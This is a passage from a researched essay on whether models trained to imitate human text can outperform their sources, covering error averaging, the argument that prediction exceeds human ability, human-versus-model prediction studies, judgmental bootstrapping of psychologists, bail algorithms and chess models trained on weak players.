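For the model to beat both experts, each must, on the whole, write more in the field where they are the better of the two. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 60 per cent of the time in their own field and 20 per cent in the other's, so both score 40 per cent on a test split evenly between law and medicine. If each writes 90 per cent of the text in their own field, the inequality holds (its left side is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32), and the model is right 56 per cent of the time at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues' proof that a model can't beat the best expert it imitates at that temperature doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every expert answers every question equally often. If the lawyer and the doctor each wrote half the text in both fields, the left side would be zero and the model would score 40 per cent.

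The inequality is necessary but not sufficient for the model to beat both people. If the lawyer were better than the doctor at everything and also wrote most of the text, the inequality would hold, but the model would sometimes copy the doctor and so do worse than the lawyer.

Selection can correct the model's answer to the five-option question with the shared mistake. The 40 and 45 per cent are shares of people, but the model learns from shares of text. If people who know the answer write about it twice as often as everyone else, the right answer makes up 57 per cent of the text and the popular mistake 32 per cent, and the model at temperature 0 is always right again. Anything more than one-eighth extra would be enough. Selection can also favour wrong answers. Cunningham points to conspiracy theories and partisan politics as subjects on which the people who write most may know least. In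 the version with scattered errors, the believers in one wrong answer would need to write more than two and a half times as much as everyone else for the model to give their answer.

Skill generalization covers questions that no single source can answer because each knows only some of the necessary facts. Suppose one person knows who wrote a book and another knows where that author was born. Neither can say where the book's author was born, so both would guess on a five-option question, and taking a vote wouldn't help. A model could answer by learning to chain facts.

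Abreu and colleagues estimate when it would learn to do this, assuming that training favours the simplest solution that fits the data. A model could memorize each two-step answer as a separate item, or it could store the single facts and a general rule for chaining them. With 1,000 single facts and a rule that takes as much storage as 200 items, chaining is simpler once the training text contains more than 1,200 different two-step answers, each of which has to come from somebody who knows both steps.

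When knowledge is divided among people, a model has fewer examples from which to learn to combine it. Suppose ten facts each link something to an author, and ten more each link that author to something else, which makes 100 possible chains. One person who knows all 20 facts can demonstrate all 100 chains. If ten people each know a different fact of each kind, they can demonstrate only ten between them. That leaves 90 answers that none of them can give, and fewer examples from which the model could learn to give them. Writing out the intermediate step, in this case the author's name, helps because the model then needs only one person's knowledge at a time and has only to select the right knowledge for each step.

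These results don't show that imitation can produce every kind of ability. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, and Abreu and colleagues exclude the discovery of new skills from their framework.

### Where overshoot should come first

If this view is right, models trained by imitation should overtake people first on tasks where people fall well short of what is possible, make different mistakes from one another, and write mostly about what they know. The first condition determines how much room there is to improve, and the other two determine how much of that improvement a model can get by copying people. When many people make the same mistake, a model can still do well if those who know better write most of the text, but if everyone makes it, the model has no one better to copy.

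In the invented Task B from the previous section, the typical person scores 50 and the best possible score is 95. On the ceiling view, a model should score only about 55. If the second view is right and people's errors are scattered, the model could get close to 95. If most people make the same mistakes and write about them freely, it could score below 50.

Researchers can check part of this before training a model by giving the task to many people and comparing their combined answers with their individual ones. In the example of the two guesses, averaging removes 400 of the 500 points of squared error, so the task is a good candidate for early overshoot. If averaging removed only 50, a model would have just as much room to improve on individual people, but it would need to find better-informed writers or combine facts from different people to use much of that room.

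## The view that predicting people takes more than human ability

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. A scientist writing up an experiment already knows the result, but a model that has read only her description of the method must work out the result from what it has learned about the subject to predict her next sentence. Yudkowsky also gives the example of news stories, in which journalists report events they didn't have to foresee.

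*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that makes the same point. The novelist writing a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but a model predicting the name just before the detective reveals it has to reason from the clues.

Yudkowsky extends the point to mistakes. Someone who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes could play you on stage, mistakes included, without being as error-prone as you are.

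### What the argument proves

The penalty in imitation training has no special value at the human level. Write *p* for the true probabilities of the next token, given everything before it, and *q* for the model's probabilities. The average penalty is

E[−log *q*] = H(*p*) + D(*p*‖*q*)

H(*p*) is the randomness that no predictor could remove. D(*p*‖*q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Any improvement that reduces D lowers the penalty, whether or not a person could have made the same improvement.

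Suppose a model is predicting the next words of an abstract, which will state whether a drug worked. A model with no information about the result gives each outcome 50 per cent and receives a penalty of 1 bit (using logarithms to base 2). If the best pharmacologists would give the true outcome 70 per cent, a model that matched them would receive a penalty of 0.51 bits, and one that gave it 90 per cent would receive only 0.15. Training favours the model that gave 90 per cent, although no person could predict the result as well.

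This proves that the objective has no human ceiling, but not that training will take a model past the human level, or in which skills it would do so first. In the example, learning enough pharmacology to raise the probability of the actual result from 50 to 90 per cent saves 0.85 bits per abstract. Learning slightly more about how scientists phrase things might save only 0.01 bits per token, but that adds up to 3 bits over a 300-token abstract. A model with limited capacity may therefore learn the phrasing long before the pharmacology.

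Finzi and colleagues tested whether training can produce a skill that the source of the data never used. In one experiment, a simple program generated a sequence of 512 symbols from a table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow another. The model saw the sequence, but only part of the table. To predict well, it had to estimate the missing probabilities from the symbols so far, which the program never had to do. The model learned to do this and to use the part of the table it could see.

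In a harder version, the program applied a fixed rule four times to a row of 32 bits, and the researchers hid some of the starting bits. The model again learned to predict as well as possible, but the computation this took grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, as if the model were trying every combination. So training can produce abilities that the source lacks, but some take far too much computation to expect in practice. Yudkowsky's example of predicting the factors of a large number is one of these, and he says that GPT models won't manage it for primes of any significant size.

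The order of the text also affects how hard it is to predict. If the two primes came before their product, a predictor would only need to multiply. Finzi and colleagues trained one model on chess games with the moves before the final position, and another on the same games with the final position first, so that it had to infer how the players got there. They then trained both on two new tasks. The models did equally well on chess puzzles, but the second, which had the harder prediction task, was considerably better at judging which side was ahead.

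### The replies from Kulveit and Christiano

Yudkowsky wrote that GPT models are trained on a harder task than being an actual human, and called this "naked mathematical truth". Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that predicting text can take more than human intelligence, but thought the comparison was wrong because human brains also try to predict what their senses will report. He argued that doing this perfectly would take an understanding of everything observable. He gave the example of a friend who analysed the data that led to the discovery of the Higgs boson, which required a human brain to model the results of a vast number of particle collisions.

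Kulveit argued that because neither task has an upper limit, what matters is how brains and models use limited resources. The simplest way for such a model to predict a person's systematic errors is often to run the same faulty process that produced them. Predicting each random slip would take far too much knowledge, so a practical model would learn only how often such slips occur.

Yudkowsky replied that he had compared the prediction task with actual human ability, not with perfect performance of the tasks humans evolved to do. He was addressing people who believe that training on human text can't make a model smarter than the people who wrote it. Kulveit agreed that this belief is mistaken, but still thought the post's reasoning was invalid. If Yudkowsky is claiming only that training keeps favouring improvement beyond the human level, the penalty formula is enough to establish it. Kulveit's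 objection still counts against the post's stronger conclusion, that it would be surprising if GPT models ended up thinking as humans do.

Paul Christiano, who led early work at OpenAI on training language models with human feedback, expects predictors to become much smarter than humans in the limit. But he doubts that a task's difficulty means much when a model is nowhere near doing it perfectly. He imagines a game of rock paper scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is in some sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but winning a third of the time isn't impressive.

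Christiano thought the more important question was whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict people, or by predicting people. One test is to ask it to forecast a news story directly, and then to predict what a person would write while reasoning through the forecast step by step. If the second forecast is better, much of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take. He thought direct prediction could use tacit knowledge that people lack, but imitating human reasoning seemed more useful for most economically valuable work. He also expected AI to transform the world well before models got near the limit, so the theoretical argument couldn't settle which approach would matter more.

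In a later review of the post, one reader wrote that the question was academic by 2024 because developers were training models in many other ways. That is a fair point about released models, but the argument is still relevant to which abilities a base model has before later training.

### A strong reasoner with learned limits

A model might have abilities beyond any person's and still write like an ordinary person. Chris van Merwijk suggested that this could happen because the simplest way for a very large model to represent many authors might be to store one idealized reasoner, better than any of them, and a list of how particular groups fall short of it. He based this on a proposed explanation of how large networks handle mislabelled data, in which they store a simple rule and a separate list of exceptions.

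Suppose the training text includes sums written by accountants and by seven-year-olds. A model could store two procedures for addition, one of them faulty, or it could store one correct procedure and the fact that seven-year-olds often forget to carry. Both approaches would predict the text equally well, but the second takes less storage if the model has to cover thousands of groups who add in roughly the same way.

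Van Merwijk and Joar Skalse listed rival possibilities for how a model might imitate many people in *what kinds of algorithms do multi human imitators learn*. The model might keep a separate imitation of each type of person and switch between them. It might instead place authors on a continuous scale, where each position turns some knowledge on and suppresses the rest. Or it might have a general understanding of the world and reason explicitly about what a given writer would know. Further training could make the third kind of model act as a writer who knows everything, but would draw much less out of the first two. Van Merwijk and Skalse offered no experiments and said they had spent less than an hour on the list, so it is best read as a set of hypotheses to test.

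One commenter argued that at least a modest version of the hypothesis must be true. A large model has memorized more of Wikipedia than any person and learned more programming languages than any programmer. A single prompt may bring out only what one kind of person knows, but by using many prompts, a user can get more out of the model than any individual could supply. Anyone who claims that the model's combined knowledge is inaccessible would have to show that no prompt and no kind of further training could make it accessible.

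Another commenter found this less far-fetched, since some knowledge might come out only if the prompt reads as though a particular sort of person wrote it, such as an American gun rights activist. No single prompt would then draw out everything the model knows. The model would still have more knowledge than any one person, but it might not be able to combine two kinds of expertise in the same answer. For example, a model that had a doctor's knowledge only when writing as a doctor, and a lawyer's only when writing as a lawyer, could fail a question about medical law that a doctor and a lawyer could answer together.

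### People and models play the same guessing game

All three views allow that models might predict text better than people do, but for a long time nobody had compared the two directly. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had people and models guess each next token in random passages from a collection of web pages. After each guess, the player saw the right answer and moved on to the next token. Sixty people, paid 30 dollars an hour, made 18,530 guesses in total.

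The human players were right 29 per cent of the time on average. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, was right 56 per cent of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller, beat every human player. Practice didn't obviously help. The seven people who made over 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

The game was somewhat unfair to people because they had to guess fragments of words as well as whole words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell how much of this was due to the fragments, because leaving them out also removes many rare names, which models know better than people do.

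The first game scored only best guesses, whereas imitation training scores probabilities. No one can write down 50,000 probabilities for each word, so in a second game 54 people compared two tokens at a time: the real next token and one from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Players chose one of 11 levels of confidence, from 1 to 99 per cent.

Comparisons like these can be used to recover a probability. Suppose there are only four possible tokens, and a player thinks the alternatives are 2, 0.5 and 0.5 times as likely as the real one. Counting the real token as 1, these add up to 4, so the player gives the real token a probability of one quarter. With 50,000 possible tokens, Shlegeris and colleagues sampled the alternatives and weighted each one by how likely GPT-2 small had been to suggest it.

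People again did worse than GPT-2 small, but this result is weaker evidence than the one from the first game. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and the estimate treats all players as if they had the same probabilities in mind. The estimate also depends heavily on whether people can express their confidence accurately, and people who predict text fairly well may still be bad at that.

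Studies of reading avoid both problems, because readers don't have to choose tokens or state probabilities. People read a word faster when they expect it. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025), models that were better at predicting text used to be better at matching people's reading times. From about 2022 the relationship reversed, because newer models predict many words that readers don't expect. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) says researchers have seen this reversal both when models get larger and when they train on more text.

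### Why fluent people are poor at it

People predict text less well than GPT-2, even though they write more coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to judge how likely each plausible continuation is, using clues that don't affect whether the text is coherent. People get little practice at this in ordinary life.

Memory also explains some of the difference. Oh and Linzen estimate that an English-speaking child has come across at most 100 million words by age 12, whereas Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. A reader who doesn't know where Elvis Presley was born can't predict "Tupelo". Models can also look back at the exact wording of earlier pages, so they easily predict a minor character's name when it returns late in a long Russian novel.

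These explanations limit what we can conclude about reasoning from the result. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that the models' advantage may come from storing more general knowledge, and that a good predictor may still be bad at planning. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that training gives as much weight to predicting "rainy" in "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of" as to predicting the country, while people care mostly about the country. A model can therefore predict much better than people on average by doing better on words that hardly anyone cares about. GPT-2 did this while remaining much worse than people at most useful tasks.

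### What models should infer first

If this view is right, models should first surpass people at inferring what a writer knew, including facts about the world, such as how an experiment came out, and facts about the writer. People rarely practise either kind of inference, so models can probably become much better at it than people are. The view gives less reason to expect models to surpass people early at skills that leave little trace in text, such as managing a project for months.

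This view also differs from the averaging view in a testable way. If nearly all experts expect an experiment to succeed and it fails, a vote among them will be wrong. But the published paper reports the failure, so a model trained on many such papers can learn to predict failure in similar cases.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) reports an early case of models predicting better than people. The researchers took abstracts from a neuroscience journal and made a second version of each with a different result. Models picked the real one 81.4 per cent of the time on average, against 63.4 per cent for 171 neuroscientists. The researchers counted the version a model gave a higher probability as its choice, rather than asking it for an answer. Base models did better than versions trained further for conversation.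 This fits the idea that a predictor's extra ability can be present in its probabilities without showing up in what it writes.

The questions that were hard for the models differed from those that were hard for the experts. The correlation in difficulty between a model and the experts averaged only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also excel at this test, so the skill needn't resemble human reasoning. But scientists write the opening of an abstract knowing how it ends, so a model may pick up hints in their framing as well as facts about the brain.

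The lead was much smaller on a test without that help. In *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), experts described 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, and models and human experts were asked to predict the results, sometimes as a number or in free text. Models from 2025 and earlier scored between 14 and 26 per cent, and human experts about 20. The experts were much better than the models at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on results they thought unpredictable to about 80 per cent on those they thought most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent throughout.

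Training a model on outcomes can greatly improve its predictions. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two AI research ideas had worked better in published tests. GPT-4.1 did about as well as chance at first, but reached 77 per cent after being trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs, rather than on experts' guesses. On a subset of 45 pairs, the paper's system got 29 right and a vote among five experts got 22. The sample is small, but the experts' near-chance score is what one would expect if the task left plenty of room to improve on human judgement.

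The evidence that models can identify authors is more anecdotal. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, April 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had named her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It also identified her from a school progress report and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, though it needed about 500 words to do so from a fantasy novel. It couldn't name friends of hers who had published little under their own names, but it sometimes guessed other people in the same social circle. Its explanations for its guesses were often nonsense, which suggests that it was using patterns it couldn't describe.

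Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the journalist Tom Chivers successfully repeated Piper's test, but he used a passage from his 2019 book, which the model may have read in training. Opus 4.7 had also received training beyond imitation, so these cases can't show what imitation alone achieved. No one asked Piper's editors or regular readers, the people most likely to recognize her style, to guess who wrote the same passages.

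## Cases in which a model of people did better than those people

The three views differ first on whether a model can do better than the people it learned from. Psychologists tested this on one kind of task decades before language models existed. They fitted a formula to a person's past judgements, used this model of the judge in the person's place, and compared its judgements with the person's. They call the method judgmental bootstrapping.

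### Formulas that copied psychologists

The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected 861 psychiatric patients' scores on a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed about half of the patients as clearly psychotic and the rest as clearly neurotic. Meehl had 29 clinical psychologists use the scores to rate each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

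In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings. The formula multiplies each of 11 test scores by a fixed weight and adds the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. This fitting is a very simple case of imitation training.

The table gives the correlation between each set of ratings and the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The last column uses this correlation to estimate how often a randomly chosen psychotic patient would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen neurotic one, assuming that ratings in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

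| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnoses | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 | 66% |
| Typical model of one psychologist | 0.31 | 68% |
| Model of the pooled ratings | 0.33 | 69% |
| Pooled ratings of all 29 | 0.35 | 70% |
| Best psychologist | 0.39 | 73% |
| Best model of one psychologist | 0.43 | 75% |
| Best formula of this kind, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 | 77% |

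Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the other patients, the model was still more accurate than its psychologist in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

A model of the whole group would meet only the weakest of Cunningham's grades, because it beat the typical psychologist but not the best psychologist or the pooled ratings. The best formula for an individual psychologist copied the third most accurate of the 29 and beat them all. But nobody could have known which formula to choose without the diagnoses. Goldberg found that neither a psychologist's agreement with the group nor how well a formula fitted their ratings was a reliable way to identify the best one.

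The gains were also small compared with the room for improvement. The typical psychologist was 0.18 below the best formula that used the same scores. Copying one psychologist closed 0.03 of that gap, and pooling all the psychologists closed 0.07.

### Where the gain comes from

The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised, treats both the truth and a person's judgement as depending on the same cues, such as test scores. The lens model equation splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

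*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Every term in it is a correlation. The last two columns give Goldberg's values.

| Term | What it measures | Typical psychologist | Pooled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r*ₐ | How well the judgements match the truth | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| *R*ₑ | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| *R*ₛ | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judgements | 0.77 | 0.89 |
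| *G* | How closely those two weighted sums agree | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| *C* | How closely the parts that the two sums miss agree | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The first half of the equation is the accuracy a judge gets from weighing the cues. It is high if the truth is predictable (*R*ₑ) and the judge gives the cues roughly the right weights (*G*) and applies them consistently (*R*ₛ). The second half is the accuracy that comes from anything a weighted sum leaves out. For example, a psychologist might notice that two scores matter only in combination, or a doctor might use something about the patient that the researchers did not record.

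A formula applies its weights perfectly consistently, so *R*ₛ becomes 1. The second half of the equation then disappears, and the formula's accuracy is *G* · *R*ₑ. Replacing the judge with the formula therefore changes accuracy by

*G* · *R*ₑ · (1 − *R*ₛ) − *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

For the typical psychologist, consistency adds 0.072 and losing the patterns subtracts 0.046, for a net gain of about 0.03. For the pooled ratings, consistency adds only 0.036, because averaging 29 people has already removed most of their day-to-day variation. Losing the patterns subtracts 0.052, so the formula does slightly worse than the group it copies. A neural network could learn some of the patterns that a weighted sum misses, so an imitator of the pooled ratings could probably do better than 0.33.

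Because it is consistent, a weighted sum can be more accurate than the person it was fitted to, even when the right answer depends on interactions between features that the sum leaves out. Goldberg describes a 1961 experiment in which people learned to judge objects by size, shape and colour. The experimenters deliberately used a rule in which the effect of one feature depended on the others. After long practice, one person's judgements correlated 0.84 with the right answers, and a weighted sum of the features, fitted to those judgements, correlated 0.89.

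Greater consistency does not improve *G*. If a psychologist gives too much weight to one score, a formula fitted to that psychologist's judgments will do so for every patient. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser pointed out in 1965 that a formula fitted to several judges would correct for each judge's peculiarities but keep any misconception they shared.

### How large the gain is across many tasks

In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) combined 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. The average correlation with the truth was 0.55 for people's judgements and 0.64 for models of those people.

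That gain of 0.09 is probably an overestimate. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy as *G* · *R*ₑ from published averages and did not test the formulas on new cases. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises. When a paper on a laboratory task gave no value for *C*, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was 0, which means the formula can't be less accurate than the judge as long as the judge's weights are at all sensible. The average gain was 0.10 in the laboratory and 0.06 in the field.

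The equation implies that a formula should help most when a weighted sum predicts the truth well, the judge is inconsistent, and the judge knows little that the formula leaves out. Karelaia and Hogarth found all three patterns in their data and reported that the economist Colin Camerer had reached similar conclusions about predictability and consistency in 1981. They also found that formulas helped less when people had to find the relevant cues instead of receiving them as a list of numbers.

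Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, restricted their review to tasks resembling real decisions and excluded studies in which judges received feedback. The average gain across the remaining 52 tasks was 0.07. They report that the formula did better than the judges in 42 tasks, but the values they list, to two decimal places, include only 35 gains, along with 6 ties and 11 losses. The median gain is 0.04.

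Formulas fell furthest short of the people they copied, by 0.14 to 0.19, when clinicians and students estimated people's IQs from inkblot tests. They also did worse at predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed and at telling from polygraph charts who was lying. They matched weather forecasters at predicting temperature and rain. The largest gains, of about 0.7, were over only eight students, who guessed other students' scores on an attitude scale. The gains of 0.16 to 0.24 over students who estimated marathon times from descriptions of the runners are more typical of the successes.

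Kaufmann and Wittmann also corrected for measurement error in the 31 studies that gave enough information. This raised the average gain to 0.23, so the simple average may be too low. But the correction depends on estimates of how unreliable each measure was, and the 31 studies are not directly comparable with the full set.

Models of judges would be most useful where nobody has outcomes to learn from, such as when a company wants to forecast sales in a country where it has never operated. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated this situation in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, using a task whose answers they knew. They asked 1,440 online workers in the United States to guess each month's average high temperature in three cities: one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, and one in the southern hemisphere. For each worker and city, the researchers fitted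 a smooth curve to the 12 guesses and used the curve in place of the guesses.

Workers who had no help were wrong by 16.1 degrees Fahrenheit on average, and the curves reduced this error by 0.75 degrees. Other workers, who could consult the temperatures of an American city of their choice, were wrong by 12.7 degrees, and the curves reduced this by 0.63. Both improvements were about 5 per cent. The curves helped most with southern cities, where the guesses were worst, and made no clear difference for American ones. Replacing each guess with the average of the guesses for the months on either side worked about as well as the curves.

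A curve can correct a stray guess for May. But the researchers expected some workers to think July is midsummer in Sydney, and a curve fitted to those workers' guesses will put midsummer in July too. This would explain why the improvement was so small even on the southern cities, where there was the most room for it.

### Bail decisions in New York

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied these decisions in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Their main algorithm learned from what released defendants went on to do, so it did not imitate the judges. But they also trained another algorithm to predict only what the judges would decide.

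"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" reports that following an algorithm's predictions of judges' bail decisions would have led to better outcomes than the judges' actual decisions. The paper argues that whatever made judges depart from the predictions, such as a bad mood or the defendant's appearance, mainly added error rather than useful information. Because the algorithm learned from many judges, it could average out differences between judges as well as each judge's good and bad days. It is therefore more like a model of Goldberg's pooled ratings than a model of one psychologist.

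Comparing the algorithm with the judges is hard because researchers see how defendants behave only if a judge released them. Suppose judges release 70 of 100 defendants, and the algorithm would also release 70, but ten of the people it picks are ones the judges jailed. Nobody knows how those ten would have behaved. They might have behaved as well as similar defendants who went free, or the judges might have noticed something in court that justified jailing them.

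Kleinberg and colleagues could partly solve this problem because courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Researchers can start with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, since their outcomes are all known. An algorithm then picks which of them to jail until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and researchers compare its results with that judge's. This works for rules that jail more people than the lenient judges did, but it can't show what would happen if courts released people whom even the lenient judges jailed.

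### Chess models trained on weak players

In chess, researchers can see the result of every game. Maia, a set of chess networks published in 2020, learned to predict the moves of online players within narrow rating ranges, such as 1100 to 1200. Maia was meant to play like a person of that level, so the natural measure of success was how often it matched the person's move. Zhang and colleagues used three versions of Maia as opponents to work out ratings for Stockfish, and then tested whether their own models could beat the players those models had learned from.

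Zhang and colleagues started from about a billion games played on the chess website Lichess in 2023, and trained separate models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and was given each game only as a string of characters listing the moves and the result, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of strength. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

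| Highest rating in the training games | Model's rating near temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1450 |
| 1300 | about 1500 |
| 1500 | no higher than its best sources |

The first result is large, since under the standard Elo formula a player rated 1450 should take about 93 per cent of the points against a player rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, no model beat its best sources, as expected from the proofs described earlier.

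Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players are less varied. On this account, a player rated 1000 is roughly a player rated 1500 who makes a lot of random mistakes, so a vote among many players rated 1000 recovers the moves of a 1500 player. But a vote among players rated 1500 can't fully recover the moves of a 2000 player, because the 2000 player also knows things that hardly any of them know.

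To check this, they measured how much players disagreed about which move to make in the same position. Disagreement was highest in games with player ratings capped at 1000, lower with a cap of 1300, and lowest with a cap of 1500. This supports their account, but they could measure disagreement only in about 3,000 common positions for each group, mostly from openings and endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once. The measure also treats disagreement between two good moves the same as disagreement between a good move and a blunder.

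The network's size could also explain these results. The two models that improved on their sources ended up near 1500, and the third didn't exceed 1500 either, which could be about the most a network of this size can achieve when it plays without seeing the board. Training larger networks on the games capped at 1500 would help separate the two explanations. If a larger network still could not exceed 1500, the lack of variety among its sources would be the more likely cause.

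To find where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues also analysed 100 games in which the model trained on the weakest players played near temperature 0 against Stockfish's lowest level. They compared each of the model's moves with 100 moves drawn from the same model at temperature 1, using Stockfish to estimate how each move affected the chance of winning. The lower temperature raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, and the model picked the move Stockfish rated best 30 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent at temperature 1.

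In most positions the lower temperature made little difference, but in some it added more than 5 points. Zhang and colleagues think this is because a weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different places, so a vote avoids most of these blunders. Their figures fit this explanation, but 5 points is only a little over twice the average gain, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on a handful of decisive moves.

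### Sources whose mistakes were random by design

Chess players' mistakes are partly random and partly not, in proportions that nobody controls. Abreu and colleagues controlled the proportions by inventing their sources. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, an online database, and replaced the people, places and other entities with fictional ones, so that no model could have already learned the facts. They then created simulated sources and gave each one a random selection of the facts and a false version of every other fact. They trained GPT-2 on 10 million short paragraphs generated from these sources.

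A language model trained on 100 sources, each right about only 20 per cent of the facts, answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it scored about the same as its sources. Accuracy at temperature 0 was so high because about 20 of the 100 sources agree on the right answer to a typical question, while the other 80 give many different wrong answers. The experiment confirms that a language model can learn the most common answer from ordinary sentences, but it doesn't measure how often real people's mistakes are that scattered.

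In a second experiment, Abreu and colleagues used specialists as the sources. They divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas and varied how strictly each source kept to the areas it knew. With enough sources, the model got nearly every question right even when each source knew only 1 per cent of the facts. The model did better when the sources kept more strictly to their own subjects.

Combining facts from different specialists was much harder. For this test the researchers used a larger model, with a billion parameters, and asked it questions that needed one fact from each of two specialists, so neither specialist could answer them alone. After training on 80,000 examples of two-step answers within single specialities, the model got 34 per cent of these questions right, compared with 20 per cent for guessing the most common answer of the right type. Accuracy rose to over 60 per cent when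 the model wrote down the intermediate step.

*Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) describes robots trained on tasks such as carrying a plate of loose tomatoes and pouring wine. The robots learned from people who controlled them remotely through software that blocked or corrected risky movements. Those people succeeded 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The trained robots, which used the same software, succeeded 60 to 70 per cent of the time, while people controlling the robots without it succeeded in at most one attempt in ten. The robots therefore did better than unaided people, but no better than the software-assisted people they had learned from.

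### Whether the gains are larger where people are weaker

If room for improvement determined how far a model outperforms the judges it imitates, the gains should be largest where the judges fall furthest short of what is possible. Karelaia and Hogarth report averages that allow a rough check, with the accuracy of the best weighted sum of the cues as an estimate of what is possible.

| Tasks | People's accuracy | Best weighted sum | Gap | Gain from using a model of the judge |
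|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by novices | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Judged by experts | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| In the laboratory | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| In the field | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| With three cues | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| With more than three cues | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Although novices and experts fell equally far short, the formulas improved on the novices by 0.11 and on the experts by only 0.01. The two groups faced different tasks, so the comparison is loose. The experts also used more information outside the listed cues, so a weighted sum of those cues is a poorer guide to what they could have achieved. Kaufmann and Wittmann likewise found a larger gain for novices (0.12) than for experts (0.03), but the order reversed when they corrected for measurement error.

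Goldberg's data are cleaner because all 29 psychologists rated the same patients. Replacing the psychologists with a formula raised accuracy by an average of 0.03 for the ten most accurate, but by only about 0.015 for the ten least accurate, who had the most room for improvement.

The lens model equation shows how this can happen. Suppose two judges both have an accuracy of 0.30 on a task where the best weighted sum would reach 0.60, and neither notices anything that a weighted sum would miss. The first judge has the right weights but applies them erratically, so *G* is 1 and *R*ₛ is 0.5. The second is perfectly consistent but has the weights badly wrong, so *G* is 0.5 and *R*ₛ is 1. A formula that copies the first judge reaches 0.60, twice the judge's own accuracy, because it removes the scattered errors. A formula that copies the second stays at 0.30 because it keeps the wrong weights.

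Chess is only weak evidence for the headroom hypothesis. The models did beat the weakest players by the most, but all three groups of players had enormous headroom, since the best programs play far better than any human. Players rated 1500 are well over a thousand points below those programs, and the model that copied them still didn't exceed them. If Zhang and colleagues' account is right, the weakest players were easiest to beat because their blunders were the most varied. The temperature guesses fit the hypothesis a little better, because the curves helped most where people did worst, but the curves removed only a small part of the error.

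Language models could gain more by imitation than the formulas that slightly outperformed psychologists and other judges. Each of those formulas usually copied one person, so it could remove only that person's inconsistency. A language model copies a great many people, so pooling is a better comparison. For Goldberg's psychologists, pooling raised the gain from 0.03 to 0.07, but the pooled ratings were still 0.11 below what the same test scores allowed. Adding more psychologists with the same training would probably have closed little of that gap, because most of the random variation had already averaged out. The remaining error came mainly from the group's typical way of reading the test.

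## Mistakes that most people share

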